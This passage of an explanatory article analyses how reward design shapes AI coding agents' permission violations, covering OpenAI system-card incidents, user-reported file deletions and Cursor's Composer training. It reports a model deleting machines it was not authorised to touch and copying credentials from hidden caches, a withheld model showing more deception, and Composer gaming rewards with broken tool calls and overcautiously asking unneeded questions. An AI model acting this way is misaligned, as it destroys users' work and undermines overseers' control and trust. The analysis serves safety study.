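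News coverage put the level-3 rates at 0.019% for Sol and 0.003% for GPT-5.5. The text of the July card gives neither figure, saying only that Sol took level-3 actions more often and that the absolute rates remained low. Level 3 also includes many non-destructive actions, such as uploading sensitive data to unapproved services. In the April card, OpenAI put the level-3 rate at 0.01% for both GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5, but it cautions that severity levels aren't directly comparable between cards.

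In one incident from internal use, a user authorised Sol to delete virtual machines 1, 2 and 3. Sol couldn't find them where it looked, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking, stopped their active processes and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that uncommitted work might have been lost. In another incident, a job couldn't read its cloud files, so Sol searched hidden caches for credentials and copied them to another machine to restart the job.

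OpenAI attributes this behaviour to overeagerness and a tendency to treat anything not clearly prohibited as allowed. It suspects that Sol's greater persistence at high reasoning settings is partly responsible, and has seen stronger effects when the instructions emphasise persistence. It doesn't say that outcome rewards caused the behaviour. It is reasonable to suspect they did, since training on task reward alone raised violations in Shen's experiments, but the cards include no test of this.

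A preview version of the card, which OpenAI published before the general release, already contained these warnings.

### The deletions of July 2026

Codex had destroyed files before GPT-5.6. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, OpenAI's investigation of complaints about an earlier model, describes reports of the agent deleting and re-creating a file when it couldn't apply a patch. If both steps succeed, the final file is correct, so an outcome reward wouldn't penalise the risk. But an interruption between the steps leaves the user without the file. In the forum thread *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user of GPT-5.4 describes asking Codex to remove unnecessary files from a project folder and losing 700 GB from the rest of the drive.

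eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes losses that several more users reported soon after GPT-5.6 launched in July. The investor Matt Shumer lost almost all the files on his Mac to a forced delete command. The developer Bruno Lemos lost the contents of a live database when Sol ran destructive tests on it.

In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, said OpenAI had investigated "a handful of reports" and found that the deletions most commonly happened when users had given Codex full access, without the sandbox that normally confines it or an automatic review of its actions. The model tried to redefine $HOME, a system variable that holds the location of the user's personal folder, to point to a temporary directory, then deleted $HOME itself by mistake. This could happen if, for instance, the new definition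 applied to one command but not the next, so that the clean-up command ran on the real folder.

This explanation fits Shumer's loss, since he had enabled full access and the command deleted his files, but not Lemos's, where the agent ran tests on the wrong database.

Neither accident closely resembles OpenAI's conflicting-edit training, in which the agent sees a user's change and has to leave it alone. In the $HOME case, the agent meant to remove its own temporary files and was wrong about what the command would delete. Training may also give the agent little reason to check what a command will delete. In a disposable test environment, the home folder usually holds nothing the task needs, so deleting it may not affect the outcome reward.

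A penalty for such deletions would rarely apply, because they are uncommon. If one attempt in 10,000 deletes the home folder, about 0.08% of groups of eight attempts contain a deletion. To train against this mistake, a designer would have to build tasks that make it likely, as OpenAI did for conflicting edits.

OpenAI's fix for this problem included a change to the software around the model. According to Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), which cites the news site The Decoder, Codex now verifies the target of any deletion command before running it. Some brief secondary reports also mention new reinforcement learning against destructive behaviour, but they don't describe the reward or give test results or a model version. OpenAI's August update to the system card, *GPT-5.6* (2026), shows that Codex was still using the July versions of the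 models on 6 August, so any protection users had gained by then probably came from the software and not from retraining.

Complaints have continued with newer models. In the GitHub bug report *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, lasertiger blames GPT-6 Sol for more than $10,000 of damage. One user's account doesn't show whether such accidents have become more or less common.

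### A model that OpenAI held back

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) quotes the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model's problems included more deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

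This was a decision about release, not a change to a reward. It suggests that OpenAI's training had not been enough to keep the model within its permissions. It is not clear from the company's statement or the reporting whether Astra was trained with penalties for violations, or what OpenAI changed before the next version.

### Composer asks questions instead of editing

Cursor trains Composer partly on the reactions of real users, while OpenAI uses a simulated user. According to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (2026), the company deploys a version of the model, turns users' responses into rewards, and trains the next version on them. Part of the reward depends on Composer's edits, so an unwanted edit lowers the reward.

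Composer learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants the model to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward did not discourage unnecessary questions, and the share of requests that led to an edit fell sharply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the behaviour. It has not published the formula for either version.

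A simple reward could produce the same behaviour. Suppose a good edit earns 1, an unwanted edit loses λ and a question earns 0. If p is the chance that an edit will be good, editing has the higher average reward only when p − (1 − p)λ is above zero, or

p > λ/(1 + λ)

The agent should edit when its chance of being right is above 50% with a λ of 1, or above 75% with a λ of 3. Some caution is useful, but asking a question takes up the user's time, which this reward leaves out. The result is the same inaction trap as in the RLVP experiments, but in a commercial product. The violation rate alone would not reveal it, because unwanted edits do become rarer.

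One remedy is to subtract a small amount c from the reward for each question, which lowers the threshold for editing to (λ − c)/(1 + λ). With a λ of 1 and a c of 0.4, the agent should edit when it is more than 30% likely to be right. If c is too large, the agent will guess when it ought to ask. Another remedy is to score the whole exchange, so that a question earns credit only if it leads to a good edit.

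One environment in OpenAI's July card covers the same problem, where the model asks for permission even though the task is clear and no policy requires confirmation. OpenAI uses the environment to measure how well a monitor can detect this behaviour from the model's reasoning.

### Broken tool calls that avoided a negative reward

Composer's other exploit came from Cursor's original decision to discard examples with invalid tool calls. The model has to write a tool call in a valid format to read a file or run a command. Composer learned to produce broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because discarded examples could never give it a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls and treating them as negative examples.

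Suppose success earns +1 and failure −1, and the training code uses these rewards directly as advantages. On a task where Composer succeeds 20% of the time, a valid attempt has an average advantage of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. An attempt with a broken call is discarded and contributes zero. Training therefore never reinforces the broken call directly, but it makes valid attempts at that task less likely, so the broken call becomes more likely. On tasks where Composer succeeds more than half the time, the average is positive and the effect reverses. This matches Cursor's observation that the broken calls appeared on tasks the model was likely to fail. Once a broken call also earns −1, a valid attempt has the higher average reward on every task the model has some chance of completing.

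Standard GRPO would be less vulnerable to this exploit. If it computed the baseline only from the valid attempts at the same task, their advantages would average zero, so training wouldn't generally push the model towards broken calls. But a real user normally sends a request once, so there is no group of attempts to compare. If the baseline came from other, easier tasks, the average advantage on hard tasks would still be negative. Cursor doesn't specify its baseline, so this is only a possible explanation of why the exploit appeared in training on live use.

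The same loophole could make a penalty for destructive commands ineffective. A command that wrecks the test machine may also crash the attempt, and if the training code discards crashed attempts, the model won't learn from the penalty in those cases.
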